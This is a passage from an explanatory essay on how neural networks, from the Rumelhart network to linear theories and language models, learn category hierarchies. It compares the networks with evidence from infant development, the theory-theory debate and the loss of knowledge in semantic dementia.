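| 4. Oak against rose | 4.6 | 4.6 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the deep network learns to distinguish animals from plants by about epoch 300, and the canary from the salmon by about epoch 460. The shallow network learns all the distinctions at nearly the same time, finishing the broad ones slightly later because it must learn larger values for them.

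Depth also makes learning look like a series of stages. Each mode stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. With smaller starting weights, the rise is shorter relative to the wait before it. So a learner that makes only tiny adjustments can seem to reorganise its knowledge suddenly.

### Does it depend on the example?

The four items were chosen by hand, so Saxe and colleagues also analysed a general method for generating hierarchical data, based loosely on evolution. A coin flip gives each property one of two values at the top of a family tree. That value then has a small chance of switching at every branch on the way down to the items. Items whose branches split recently therefore share more properties than those whose branches split long ago.

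For data of this kind, with many properties, they proved that broader splits have larger singular values, so a deep network that starts from small weights must learn them first. The learning time rises roughly with the square root of the number of groups at a level, so each finer level takes longer to learn than the one before.

With different training data, a network can learn middle-level categories before broad ones. Saxe and colleagues showed that the middle level can have the largest singular values if members of neighbouring categories tend to have opposite properties. People also learn middle-level categories first in some experiments with artificial objects, and they prefer basic-level names.

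But their formula implies that, in the regular trees they analyse, the network learns the bird–fish distinction before the animal–plant distinction only if birds have less in common with fish than with plants. Real birds have more in common with fish, so the advantage in naming probably has another source, such as how often people use the names.

### When salmon can fly

While some modes are in place and others are not, the network gives wrong answers that its training has never supported. The table shows its outputs if each stage finishes before the next begins:

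| Output | After mode 1 | After mode 2 | After modes 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| canary can move | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| canary can fly | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| salmon can fly | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| oak can move | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

After learning mode 1, the network outputs the average over all four items. One in four can fly, so the output for flying is 0.25 for every item. After learning mode 2, it outputs the average over the animals for each animal and the average over the plants for each plant. Half the animals can fly, so the salmon's output for flying rises to 0.5. Mode 3 then lowers it by 0.5, to 0. The output rose at first even though the target for flying was 0 every time the salmon appeared in training.

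In practice, the stages overlap. The output for "salmon can fly" peaks at about 0.30 if every mode starts at 0.01 and at about 0.43 if every mode starts at 0.0001, because smaller starting weights keep the stages further apart.

Training can make this error grow because it reduces the total error over all items and properties. Before training, the squared errors in the example add up to about 12, one for each 1 in the table. Each completed mode removes the square of its strength, so the total falls by 7, then by 3, and then by 1 twice. Mode 2 reduces the total from 5 to 2 while making the answer about the salmon worse. Saxe and colleagues proved that such errors never occur in the shallow network, where every output moves steadily from its starting value to its target.

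Children also believe things that they can't have learned by observation; some say, for example, that worms have bones. The preschooler said that an echidna had feet that couldn't be seen, and that a figurine had no feet, although its feet were visible. Theory-theorists took these answers as a sign that the child held an implicit theory of movement. Rogers and McClelland propose that the echidna's fur and eyes were enough to prompt the answer about its feet, because these features go together with feet in other animals.

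They found similar errors in the Rumelhart network after training it on 21 plants and animals. In this training set, having leaves went along with the other properties of plants, but the pine had no leaves. The canary was the only animal that could sing. At epoch 1500, the network strongly activated "leaves" for the pine and failed to activate "sing" for the canary, although training had repeatedly corrected both errors.

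The linear theory suggests why the error about the pine was so strong. A network that has learned what plants have in common, but not how pines differ, gives an output for leaves close to the proportion of plants that have them. If seven out of eight plants have leaves, that proportion is 0.88. The output of 0.5 for whether salmon can fly looks more like uncertainty than a strong error.

The comparison with children is loose. The network had been trained on the pine, so its error contradicted its own training, whereas the child had presumably never seen an echidna and was guessing about its feet. The figurine is a closer match to the canary, since in both cases the evidence was available and had no effect. The child also gave the feet as the reason why the echidna could move, while the network gives no reasons. Still, the simulation undermines the inference from a child's false belief to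 an implicit theory, because a network with no such theory also produces answers that contradict its experience.

### How far a new fact spreads

The same equations determine how the network generalises. In the hidden layer, an item's position along each mode is √a times the item's number in the mode's pattern, where a is the mode's current strength. After the network has learned modes 1 and 2, the canary and the salmon therefore have identical hidden patterns, and they separate only when mode 3 grows.

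Now suppose that the network learns a new fact, that canaries have some property x. Saxe and colleagues assume that it stores this by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit, which leaves older knowledge intact. The new property then spreads to other items according to how similar their hidden patterns are:

output for item j = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (hᵢ · hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the canary's hidden pattern and hⱼ is the other item's. The dot means multiplying the two patterns unit by unit and adding the results.

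After mode 1, every item has the same pattern, so the network's output for x is as strong for the salmon, the oak and the rose as for the canary. After mode 2, the output is still 1 for the salmon but only 0.21 for the two plants. After all four modes, it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the plants. Children's generalisations also tend to become more specific with age, and in the network this narrowing follows directly from the order in which the modes grow.

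### Typical members and prototypes

In the linear theory, the data determine both the weights of features and the members of a category. Earlier definitions of typicality often required the theorist to set the weights by hand or to know the members in advance.

Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for a distinction as its number in the mode's item pattern, v. They define the prototype as the mode's property pattern, u. With the strengths scaled as in the example, each one determines the other:

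vᵢ = (1/s) × the sum of uₘ over the properties m that item i has

uₘ = (1/s) × the sum of vᵢ over the items i that have property m

The canary's scores as an animal are 0 for growing, 0.58 for moving and 0.29 for flying, which total 0.87. Dividing by 1.73 gives a typicality of 0.5, as in the table of modes. A worm that grows and moves but has none of the other properties would score 0.33 against the same prototype, making it a less typical animal.

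A mode contributes u × s × v to the output, so typical items produce stronger responses on the properties that matter for the distinction. If stronger responses are also quicker, this would explain why people classify a sparrow as a bird faster than they do a penguin. The argument concerns only the direction of the effect, and Saxe and colleagues do not fit the model to people's typicality ratings.

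A single mode places typical birds at one end and typical fish at the other, so an item counts as a typical bird partly by being unlike a fish. This seems odd. Rosch's idea of family resemblance did include a contrast with other categories, but people presumably don't judge how typical a sparrow is by comparing it with fish in particular.

### When does a category stand out?

In the Rumelhart network, categories formed around properties that occur together. Saxe and colleagues worked out how large and how reliable such a group of properties must be for a category to form around it.

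They imagined a world with N₀ objects and Nf features. Hidden in it is a category of K₀ objects and Kf features. A member of the category has each of these features with probability p, while everywhere else a feature occurs with a lower probability q. They then defined a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and a measure of coherence, C:

SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

C = SNR × K₀Kf / √(N₀Nf)

If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all, because chance patterns in the data are as strong as the real one. Above 1, it learns the category better as C rises.

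Suppose a dataset has 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, and one category spans 40 of the objects and 40 of the features. If members have each of the category's features 60% of the time, and the background rate is 20%, the signal-to-noise ratio is (0.4)² / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1. The category's coherence is then 1,600 / √1,600,000, or about 1.26, which is just above the threshold. With 30 objects and 30 features, the coherence would be 0.71, and the category would be indistinguishable from noise.

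By Saxe and colleagues' own formula for accuracy, the overlap between the learned feature pattern for the larger category and the true pattern is only about 0.43, where 1 would be perfect, even though they say a network can easily learn that category. Doubling the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) raises the overlap to 0.75. The threshold is exact only for very large worlds.

This states the answer to Murphy and Medin's worry about circularity mathematically. Each mode contains both the members and the features, and learning strengthens them together. But the answer depends on the data containing enough signal, and the formula doesn't guarantee that children's experience provides it.

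### What the simple network leaves out

The theory has exact solutions because of three simplifying assumptions: the network is linear, the items are unrelated in the input, and the learner starts with almost no knowledge.

Because the network is linear, it can respond to the same item differently in different contexts only by adding the effects of the item and the context. The Rumelhart network needs its nonlinear activation function to combine "canary" with "can" or "has". Saxe and colleagues say their network also doesn't capture causal reasoning, the effects of brain damage, or the assignment of objects to roles in an event.

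The equations also apply to a network that starts with small, balanced weights, so they fit the first growth of knowledge much better than its later revision. They do not describe a child who learns about fish at six, because that child already knows a great deal.

A mode also depends on the whole table, so the theory doesn't give each category a fixed identity. Saxe and colleagues show this by adding an eighth property, "brightly coloured", which the canary and the rose have. The third mode then separates bright things from dull ones, with a strength of about 1.36 instead of 1, and the fourth groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. The salmon is now grouped differently even though its own properties haven't changed. The effect is this large partly because the table is so small, but it shows that we can't expect every set of facts to produce distinctions as neat as "animals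 against plants" and "canary against salmon".

The assumption about the input is perhaps the most artificial. Real robins and sparrows look alike before a child knows anything about them. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved a related linear model in which both the inputs and the targets have structure. They used four kinds of object: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden patterns.

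In their model, the growth rate of a mode is proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. A distinction that is strong in the inputs therefore has an advantage, even if another better predicts an object's other properties. A linear network cannot learn a distinction that is missing from its inputs.

Yang and colleagues also asked whether the network represents shape in the same way for red and blue objects. They took the difference between the hidden patterns for red squares and red circles, did the same for the blue ones, and measured how closely the two differences point in the same direction. A value of 1 means that they are parallel. The final value is:

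(1 − r) / (1 + r)

The quantity r is the square root of the product of two ratios, one for the inputs and one for the targets. Each ratio is the strength of the mode that mixes shape and colour divided by the strength of the shape mode. If both ratios are 0.5, r is 0.5 and the final value is 0.33. If either ratio is zero, r is zero and the final value is 1. So a consistent representation of a concept can come from what the objects look like or from what the network has to predict about them.

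The linear theory remained a good approximation when the linear units were replaced with nonlinear ones that used erf, a smooth S-shaped function. With ReLU, a function common in modern networks that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the hidden patterns depended more on the inputs and less on the targets. The Rumelhart network uses S-shaped units, so the linear theory is probably a better guide to it than to many later networks.

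### Switching pathways on and off

Another way to go beyond linear networks is to let parts of a network switch on and off. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analysed "gated" networks, in which each example activates only some units or connections. The active part behaves linearly, so much of the earlier mathematics still applies, but the network as a whole can solve problems that a linear network cannot, such as exclusive-or, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. On this problem, their exact solution closely matched the learning curve of an ordinary ReLU network that started from small weights.

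They also studied a network with several groups of inputs and several groups of outputs, which had to learn to pass information from any input group to any output group. It could use a separate pathway for each combination or one hidden layer shared by all of them. The shared pathway learns faster because every combination trains it, while each separate pathway is trained by only one. When a network contains both kinds, the shared pathway tends to reduce the error first.

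Rogers and McClelland had to build in the shared weights that their convergence principle requires. The race between pathways suggests that learning may favour such sharing wherever the wiring permits it. Once training covered about 40% of the combinations, the shared pathway won reliably, and the network could handle combinations absent from its training. Experiments with transformed images from two standard datasets gave a similar figure.

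The race shares the linear theory's weakness of depending on small starting weights. When the starting weights were large, the error fell smoothly rather than in steps, and the network formed no shared representation. It was accurate on the combinations it was trained on but failed on new ones. The researchers also specified by hand which pathways each example could use, so a full account would still have to explain how a network learns to select them.

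### The same order in text

Networks that learn from text use statistics about which words occur together, rather than a table of items and properties. Word2vec (2013) gives each word a list of numbers and adjusts them to predict which words appear near one another. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced word2vec's error measure with a simpler approximation that trains and performs much like the original. This let them solve for the whole course of learning from the statistics of the text. The model learns one independent dimension after another, as the deep linear network does.

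Large language models learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) applied singular value decomposition to a table of which words can follow which contexts, much as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli did with items and properties. They showed that, in a simplified version of the training problem, the time at which a network learns a mode is inversely proportional to that mode's singular value.

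They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20, it distinguished contexts that should end with an animal from those that should end with a plant. It learned narrower distinctions, such as which organisms live in water or reproduce with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200. The Rumelhart network showed the same progression, although its design is very different.

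The proof doesn't cover the transformer itself. It uses squared error instead of the measure language models normally use, and it treats the representation of each context as a set of numbers that can be adjusted freely, whereas a real network has to compute it from the words. The individual modes of more natural text also don't usually correspond to recognisable concepts. In samples from children's stories and Wikipedia, Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine five to seven modes to recover groups such as past-tense verbs, months and numbers.

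Frequency also affects the order of learning. In another of their experiments, two classes appeared in many contexts and two appeared in only one each. The network separated the common classes first and the rare ones later, although neither pair was broader in meaning. A large singular value can reflect how often something occurs as well as how many properties go together. Some words are far more common than others in ordinary language, so a network could learn a fine distinction between two common things before a broad one between rare kinds.

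## Do children's concepts develop as the network's do?

The Rumelhart network separates plants from animals well before it separates birds from fish. If children's knowledge grows the same way, babies should at some stage treat a dog and a fish as the same kind of thing, but a dog and a chair as different kinds. Whether psychologists find such a stage depends a good deal on how they test the babies.

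### Looking and handling

Three-month-olds can do little except look, so researchers measure how long they look. The baby sees a series of cat photographs and gradually loses interest. If a photograph of a horse revives that interest and a new cat does not, the baby has noticed a difference between the two kinds. Eimas and Quinn reported this result for cats and horses in 1994, and Quinn and colleagues had earlier reported it for cats and dogs. Babies therefore seem to make quite narrow distinctions almost from the beginning, whereas the network learns broad ones first.

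Rogers and McClelland reply that the babies may be learning the difference between cats and horses during the experiment. The effect appears only when the cats look much like one another and unlike the horses. Very young infants can also learn to group patterns of random dots, which they cannot have known anything about beforehand. Looking studies find broad distinctions, such as mammals against furniture, as well as narrow ones. These experiments seem to measure how quickly a baby learns the regularities in the pictures, and they reveal little about what the baby already knew about cats.

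Researchers can use object-examination studies with infants from about seven months old. The infant handles several toys from one category, one at a time, and then a toy from another. If the infant examines the last toy for longer, this suggests that the infant sees it as something different. Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough used this method in 1993 and found that infants of nine and eleven months distinguished toy birds from toy aeroplanes, although all the toys had outstretched wings. The same infants did not distinguish dogs from fish, which look much less alike. In studies that control for appearance, infants tell animals from furniture at around seven to nine months, but birds from fish or chairs from tables only later.

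David Rakison suspected that the infants were sorting the toys by parts, such as an animal's legs or a vehicle's wheels, which they could do without knowing anything about animals. To test this, he and his colleagues made hybrids, such as cows with wheels and truck bodies with animal legs. Twelve-month-olds treated the trucks with legs like ordinary animals and the cows with wheels like ordinary vehicles. Rakison concluded that from the start infants notice large external parts and how things move, and that they later attach other knowledge to these features.

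Sabina Pauen's experiments with 11-month-olds are hard to explain this way. She used stylised toy animals and toy furniture with similar legs and textures, and the knobs on the furniture were identical to the eyes on the animals. The infants still told the two groups apart as reliably as infants given realistic toys. Rogers and McClelland point out that Rakison's hybrids set two very informative features against everything else, while Pauen's toys offered no single feature to go by. A baby who relies on legs and wheels when they are available may be able to use weaker cues when they are not.

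They also think babies could learn that legs are important, just as the network learns which properties matter, because legs go along with faces, fur, and a certain way of moving and reacting. This is plausible, but a proper test would require a record of what babies see.

### Evidence from eye tracking and brain scans

In *Visual object categorization in infancy* (2022), Spriet, Abassi, Hochmann and Papeo tracked infants' eyes as they looked at pairs of pictures, rather than using habituation or toys. The infants were 4, 10 and 19 months old, and the pictures came from eight categories. If infants looked much longer at one picture than at the other, the researchers counted the two as dissimilar. They combined the results from many pairs to work out how each age group organised the whole set. At 4 months, infants mostly looked at whatever was visually striking. By 10 months, their looking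 patterns separated living from non-living things. Finer categories appeared between 10 and 19 months, in what the researchers call a "category spurt".

This is good evidence for the order that Rogers and McClelland propose, because it comes from measuring where babies look, and earlier results from that method had seemed to contradict them. It is weaker evidence about what babies know, because animals and artefacts differ in visible ways, such as how curved their outlines are, and a baby could come to prefer one kind of outline without expecting anything else of the object.

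In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age* (2026), O'Doherty and colleagues scanned the brains of more than a hundred awake two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from twelve categories. The babies already had visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain where, in adults, activity differs with the kind of object in view. So the visual system separates quite specific kinds of things several months before infants treat toy animals and toy furniture differently.

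These two findings are compatible if the early patterns reflect how things look. But they count against one feature of the Rumelhart network, which gives each item its own input unit and so starts with no similarities between items. A two-month-old's visual system evidently supplies many. The linear model of Yang, Saxe and Latham, in which a distinction that is strong in the inputs has a head start, is closer to a real baby in this respect. The claim that infants learn broad distinctions first therefore holds only where appearance does not already reveal an item's category, a qualification that Rogers and McClelland make themselves.

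This kind of differentiation also continues long after infancy. In 1979, Frank Keil reported that schoolchildren learn broad distinctions before finer ones about which descriptions make sense for which things, such as whether a rock can be hungry.

### Why children say "dog" before "animal"

Children usually learn the word "dog" before "animal" or "poodle", and psychologists long took this as evidence that they form the middle-level concept first. Rogers and McClelland accept that children learn the words in this order but argue that they form broad concepts first. In their account, children move from broad to narrower distinctions between seven and nine months of age, before they name anything. By the time they start to talk, they already represent dogs and cats as quite different.

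The four-item example from the linear theory shows why this timing matters. Suppose someone teaches the network a new name for the canary. If the network has learned only to tell animals from plants, the name spreads to the salmon at full strength, as any other new fact would. This is correct if the name is "animal" but not if it is "bird". Once the network has learned all the distinctions, a narrow name spreads little beyond the items it fits, but the network needs separate practice on several different animals to learn a broad name.

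Parents also say "dog" far more often than "animal", so in their book Rogers and McClelland gave the network the middle-level names more often. Frequency alone would not be enough, because a child who constantly heard "dog" but had not yet separated dogs from other animals would learn to call all of them dogs. Young children do sometimes call a cat or a sheep "dog", and these errors fade as they learn more.

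One difficulty is that babies understand some words long before they speak, at an age when they are supposed to make only broad distinctions. Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley found in 2012 that infants of six to nine months tend to look at the right picture when a parent names a common food or body part. Some trials showed a single scene, such as several foods on a table, which required a finer distinction, but the others paired a food with a body part, so a broad one was enough. Bergelson and Richard Aslin later varied the pairs in *Nature and origins of the lexicon in 6-mo-olds* (2017). Six-month-olds found the named picture when the alternative was unrelated, as with a car and some juice, but did much worse when it was related, as with a car and a pushchair. We would expect this if early word meanings were coarse.

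### Colour for food, shape for toys

Theory-theorists especially emphasise findings from older children, which seemed to show that a causal theory guides what children learn. In Macario's experiment, for example, preschoolers generalised by colour when they thought an object was food and by shape when they thought it was a toy. Similarly, adding one fact about some new objects, either that they had roots or that they had skin, changed which of them the network treated as alike.

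By Rogers and McClelland's reasoning, telling a child that the toy alligator likes to eat the object would have the same role as "has roots" does for the network. It would lead the child to group the object with foods, whose colour varies with taste and ripeness.

If this is right, it should be possible to change which features a child relies on by changing the child's experience. Linda Smith and colleagues did this in a study published in 2002. They taught 17-month-olds the names of four unfamiliar categories of object, each with a characteristic shape, in weekly play sessions over about two months. Afterwards, the children extended new names to other objects of the same shape, which children of that age do not usually do consistently. They also learned names for objects outside the laboratory faster than untrained children. The study concerned naming, not food, but it shows children learning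 to prefer one feature from fairly few examples, without anyone explaining why shape matters.

### How children extend new facts

Susan Carey studied how children generalize a newly learned fact. She told them, for instance, that people have an unfamiliar organ, then asked which other things have it. Four-year-olds who learned this about people extended it to other animals, and more readily to those that resembled people. Four-year-olds who learned it about dogs extended it much less, even to other animals. Ten-year-olds and adults relied less on people as the model and thought animals in general might have the organ.

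Carey takes this change as evidence that the child has acquired a new theory. The four-year-old understands eating, growing and breathing as things that people do for psychological or social reasons, and may think something grows because it "gets the idea" from other growing things. By ten, the child understands these as parts of one biological system, which plants share. Rogers and McClelland object that neither Carey nor anyone else has explained how a child gets from one theory to the next.

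In their own simulations, they try to show that a network which learns gradually, by one rule, can change in the ways that Carey took as signs of a changing theory. They list four such changes: children generalise differently as they get older, they generalise some kinds of property differently from others, they become more selective about this with age, and groups once separate can merge. The simulations do not reproduce the children's answers to Carey's questions.

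In one simulation, the network was taught that a maple "can queem", "has queem" or "is queem". "Queem" is a made-up word, so the network could generalize only from the relation ("can", "has" or "is") and what it had already learned about maples. After 500 epochs of earlier training, it extended the new fact to the other plants but not to the animals, with almost no difference between the relations. After 2,500 epochs, it extended the three facts differently.

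The difference comes from the Hidden layer, where the patterns for two plants can be similar for one relation and different for another. Trees and flowers have different parts but can do nothing except grow, so the network must separate them to produce the right outputs when the relation is "has", but not when it is "can". Early in training, the network has not yet learned to separate the items differently for different relations.

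Older children and adults make a similar distinction between having an internal organ and liking to live in a certain place. One could say they have two theories, one of anatomy and one of habitats. The network's behavior suggests that enough experience with each kind of property is sufficient to learn the distinction, but it doesn't show that children lack the theories.

The tendency Carey found in young children to reason outwards from people also seems to depend on experience. Ross, Medin, Coley and Atran (2003), in *Cultural and experiential differences in the development of folkbiological induction*, gave similar questions to city children, rural children and Native American children of the Menominee people in Wisconsin. The tendency was clearest among the city children, who presumably knew people much better than any other animal. This result favours accounts in which what children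 experience shapes what they infer, including the network account, and is harder to reconcile with the idea that every child begins with a psychological theory of living things.

### When groups merge

Splitting large groups into smaller ones cannot explain all of conceptual development, because children sometimes put together things they used to keep apart. According to Carey, children group animals and plants together as living things only in later childhood. In another simulation, Rogers and McClelland gave the network two conflicting sources of similarity. The items' outward properties appeared often but did not fit together well, while their other properties appeared less often but covaried coherently across several relations. The network first grouped the items by outward appearance and later regrouped them by the coherent properties.

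The linear theory can be extended to show how a frequent but weaker pattern can come first and then lose its lead. Suppose that items fall into one set of groups by appearance and a different set by kind, and that separate properties carry the two groupings. Let the appearance mode have a strength of 1 and the kind mode a strength of 2, but let training on appearance be three times as frequent. Greater frequency speeds up a mode's growth without changing the level it finally reaches. In the equation for a mode's growth, it multiplies the time by three. If both modes start at 0.01, their strengths are as follows, with time in units of τ:

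| Time | Appearance | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.87 |

At time 1, the network's hidden patterns are more similar for items that look alike, but by time 2 they are more similar for items of the same kind. The learning rule and the training set stay the same throughout, yet an observer who saw only the two snapshots could easily suppose that the learner had adopted a new principle of classification.

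This reproduces only part of what Carey meant. On Carey's view, a ten-year-old who groups plants with animals has understood that the same kind of process makes both take in food, grow and die, whereas the network only comes to treat two items as similar. The network also regroups because its training set contains the coherent properties from the start, while children often learn the important facts about plants by being told them at school.

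### The raccoon that looks like a skunk

Keil's experiments from the 1980s are probably the hardest for similarity-based theories to explain. Keil told children that doctors had operated on a raccoon, dyeing its fur black, adding a white stripe, and putting a sac of smelly stuff inside its body. It now looked and smelled like a skunk, and the children saw a picture of it. Most five-year-olds said it was a skunk, while most nine-year-olds said it was still a raccoon.

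The older children had disregarded almost every property they could see. Five-year-olds could do the same in a story where the raccoon was only wearing a skunk costume, and mostly said it was still a raccoon. In both stories the final picture shows something like a skunk, so a model that goes by the final appearance must give the same answer to both. Children also take account of how the animal came to look that way.

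Rogers and McClelland's explanation is that children learn what tends to follow from different kinds of event. Most five-year-olds have worn a costume, taken it off, and know they were the same person underneath, but they have much less experience of surgery. As children learn more about animals, they find that insides, parents and behaviour go together more reliably than colour and smell do, and they come to give these features more weight in judging what an animal is.

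The Rumelhart network cannot represent any of this. Activation passes through it once, from a single item and a single relation to a set of properties, so it cannot register that an operation came before the stripe. Rogers and McClelland therefore propose a recurrent network, in which connections loop back so that activation from one moment affects what happens at the next. Such a network would receive a sequence of sights, sounds and words, and would learn by predicting what comes next. A costume and an operation would leave it in different states, so it could give different answers about the same final picture.

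They described this network but did not simulate the raccoon case. They trained and tested networks to get the results on coherence, feature weighting and the queem facts, then extrapolated from those results to explain Keil's experiments. A reader may therefore find the simulations convincing but be less convinced by that explanation.

### Causes and correlations

Keil, Carey and other theory-theorists can accept nearly all of the simulation results and still object that the simulations leave out causal understanding. A network can learn that wings, feathers and flight occur together, but a person also understands that birds fly because they have wings, and that a bird would stop flying if it lost them. Correlations alone don't establish this, because different causes can produce the same correlations. A falling barometer goes along with rain, for example, but nobody expects pushing down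 the needle to cause a storm.

Very young children seem to distinguish between things that cause an effect and things that merely accompany it. In experiments that Alison Gopnik and David Sobel published in 2000, children aged two to four saw that some blocks made a machine light up and play music. The experimenter called one of these blocks a "blicket" and asked for another. The children often chose a block that had also set off the machine, even when a different block looked more like the first. In a second version, the experimenter held a block in the air and set off the machine by hand, so the block still appeared together with the light and music. The children then relied much less on the machine's response.

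A connectionist can answer that the two events differ because a block touches the machine in one and a hand touches it in the other, and a two-year-old has watched hands make many things happen. A network that learned from whole events could learn this difference, because contact and its effects covary too. But the children needed only a few demonstrations, and the answer relies on the same recurrent network that Rogers and McClelland had only proposed. It is also unclear how such a network would predict the effect of an intervention it had never observed. The simulations show that covariation can explain much of what theory-theorists had credited to causal knowledge, but not that it can replace causal knowledge.

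### What infants bring with them

Many theory-theorists think children are born with some knowledge of particular domains, such as living things or physical objects. Rochel Gelman and others argue that without such knowledge, a learner could not tell which of countless features to attend to. The simulation of coherent covariation counters the general form of this argument, since the network starts with none and still finds the useful features.

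Studies of infants also provide direct evidence of early preferences. Bertenthal found that three-month-olds distinguish biological from mechanical motion. Simion, Regolin and Bulf showed in 2008 that two-day-old babies prefer to look at dots that trace the movements of a walking hen over dots that move at random. Babies that young have had very little chance to learn how animals move.

Rogers and McClelland acknowledge that their principles "will not and cannot refute the possibility" that other factors, such as innate biases, contribute. They argue that if general learning can produce a pattern, the pattern alone is no evidence for innate knowledge. That seems correct, and it means the case for innate knowledge depends on studies of newborns, who have had little time to learn. A tendency to watch things that move like animals is also much less than a theory of biology, and could simply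 give a general learning system more examples to work with.

Mandler, whose position lies between the two camps, makes a related criticism. On Mandler's view, infants form their first concepts by analysing what they see into simple notions, such as moving by itself or responding to something at a distance. A dog and a bird move differently, but both start moving without a push, and the infant registers this similarity. Mandler regards this as a different kind of knowledge from knowing what dogs and birds look like. Rogers and McClelland hold that the same learning process produces both. In their account, the network's input corresponds to perception, and the patterns in its middle layers correspond to concepts.

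Mandler's commentary on their theory, *Some suggested additions to the semantic cognition model* (2008), calls it "a powerful account" and praises how it handles much of early concept formation. But the model has no attentional biases, so it has nothing like a baby's fascination with moving things. It also doesn't separate what a child takes in directly from what the child learns through mistaken predictions. The harder objection is that coherent covariation alone cannot explain why people can think about and report some of the regularities they learn but not others, since both kinds involve properties that vary together. Regularities that people can't report still affect their behaviour. Most adults, for example, can tell a man's face from a woman's at a glance but have trouble explaining how.

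In their reply to the commentaries, Rogers and McClelland say that whether a model's departure from its underlying theory is a useful simplification or a serious flaw depends partly on what the model is for. By that standard, leaving out attention looks like a simplification, since a modeller could easily train the network more on some properties than on others. The absence of explicit knowledge seems a more serious problem, because every item's pattern in the Representation layer affects the network's answers in the same way, and the theory doesn't distinguish knowledge that people can reflect on from knowledge that they can't.

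### Languages that divide events differently

Languages often divide the same domain differently, although people who live in the same world should arrive at much the same categories if categories reflect the way properties go together in it (coherent covariation). English uses "cut" for cutting both bread with a knife and paper with scissors, while Dutch has separate everyday verbs, *snijden* and *knippen*. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, classifies such events partly by whether the material comes apart along the grain or across it. Majid and Huettig (2008), in *A crosslinguistic perspective on semantic cognition*, accept that coherent covariation explains a range of findings, but find its role "less clear" when languages name the same domain differently.

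The network learns partly from what people say, which Rogers and McClelland treat as essentially no different from other information. A Dutch child hears one verb with knives and another with scissors, so the verbs become properties that covary with the tools. This could explain how children learn the categories of their own language, but not why languages settled on different categories. It also leaves open how strongly words should influence a child's concepts compared with everything else the child observes.

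In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name sixty household containers and to sort them by similarity. The three groups of speakers grouped the containers differently when naming them but sorted them in much the same way. The Rumelhart network can accommodate this result, because the "ISA" relation can give items similar patterns in the Hidden layer even when their patterns in the Representation layer differ. But the network learned names from only one language, in a hierarchy where each name applied to a group that already shared many other properties. A stricter test would train two networks on the same objects, each with the names used in a different language, and compare the networks' naming and internal similarities with the speakers' naming and sorting.

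## Does damage to the network resemble the loss of knowledge in dementia?

The Rumelhart network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, and damage to it should remove the fine ones first. Researchers can check this prediction in semantic dementia, a disease in which the front parts of both temporal lobes gradually waste away and general knowledge disappears, while most other abilities last for years. One patient, Mr M, could still direct his wife along a country route they hadn't driven recently, but then he pointed at the sheep in a field and asked her what they were.

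### Patients who lose the details first

Elizabeth Warrington described three such patients in 1975. They could see well and remember everyday events, but they were losing their knowledge of objects and words. They lost specific features of meaning before general ones, as Silveri (2025) recounts in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*.

Warrington explained this as a loss that starts at the bottom of Quillian's hierarchy and works upwards. But the hierarchy stores "can sing" at the canary node and "has skin" two links above it, so damage to the canary node should cut off access to both facts. Although assuming that people start at the top and work down would avoid this problem, the model would then no longer explain why people confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary has skin", which was the main evidence for it.

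Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed a patient called JL, who named the same drawings several times over 18 months:

| Picture | September 1991 | March 1992 | March 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | correct | correct | animal |
| Chicken | correct | correct | animal |
| Duck | correct | bird | dog |
| Swan | correct | bird | animal |
| Eagle | duck | bird | horse |
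| Ostrich | swan | bird | animal |
| Peacock | duck | bird | vehicle |
| Penguin | duck | bird | part of animal |
| Rooster | chicken | chicken | dog |

At first, JL mistakenly gave birds the names of other birds. Six months later JL answered "bird" to almost everything, and a year after that most of the answers were "animal" or the name of a familiar mammal. At one stage JL called every land animal a cat, a dog or a horse. "Dog" is no more general than "duck", so JL was not simply replacing specific names with more general ones, but also using the names of a few familiar animals for the others.

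Patients' drawings show the same pattern without relying on words. Two other patients, IF and DC, copied pictures well while they could see them. After a delay of about ten seconds, IF drew a camel with no hump, and DC drew a swan with a long neck and four legs, adding a feature typical of animals in general but not of birds.

Copying a picture after a delay depends partly on remembering the picture. Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, avoided this problem by asking 19 patients to draw things from their spoken names. One patient's duck had a beak and two legs at first, but four legs a year later. Another patient's horse lost its mane, then its upright ears and its tail. A third patient drew an aeroplane with four wings that looked just like the legs on the tiger they drew. The patients did not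 all draw the same animals, and only three drew at three different times, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the pattern than as a measurement of it.

### Why the details are vulnerable

In a trained network, similar things have similar patterns, so a small disturbance can turn the canary's pattern into something close to the robin's, but only a much larger one can make it resemble the oak's.

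To see how much difference this makes, suppose the canary's pattern lies 2 units from the robin's, 6 from the salmon's and 12 from the oak's. Damage shifts the canary's pattern by a random amount, normally distributed around zero, along the line towards one of the others. The network confuses the two items if the shift takes the pattern past the halfway point.

| Standard deviation of the shift | Canary taken for robin | Canary taken for salmon | Canary taken for oak |
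|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 3 | 37% | 16% | 2% |
| 6 | 43% | 31% | 16% |

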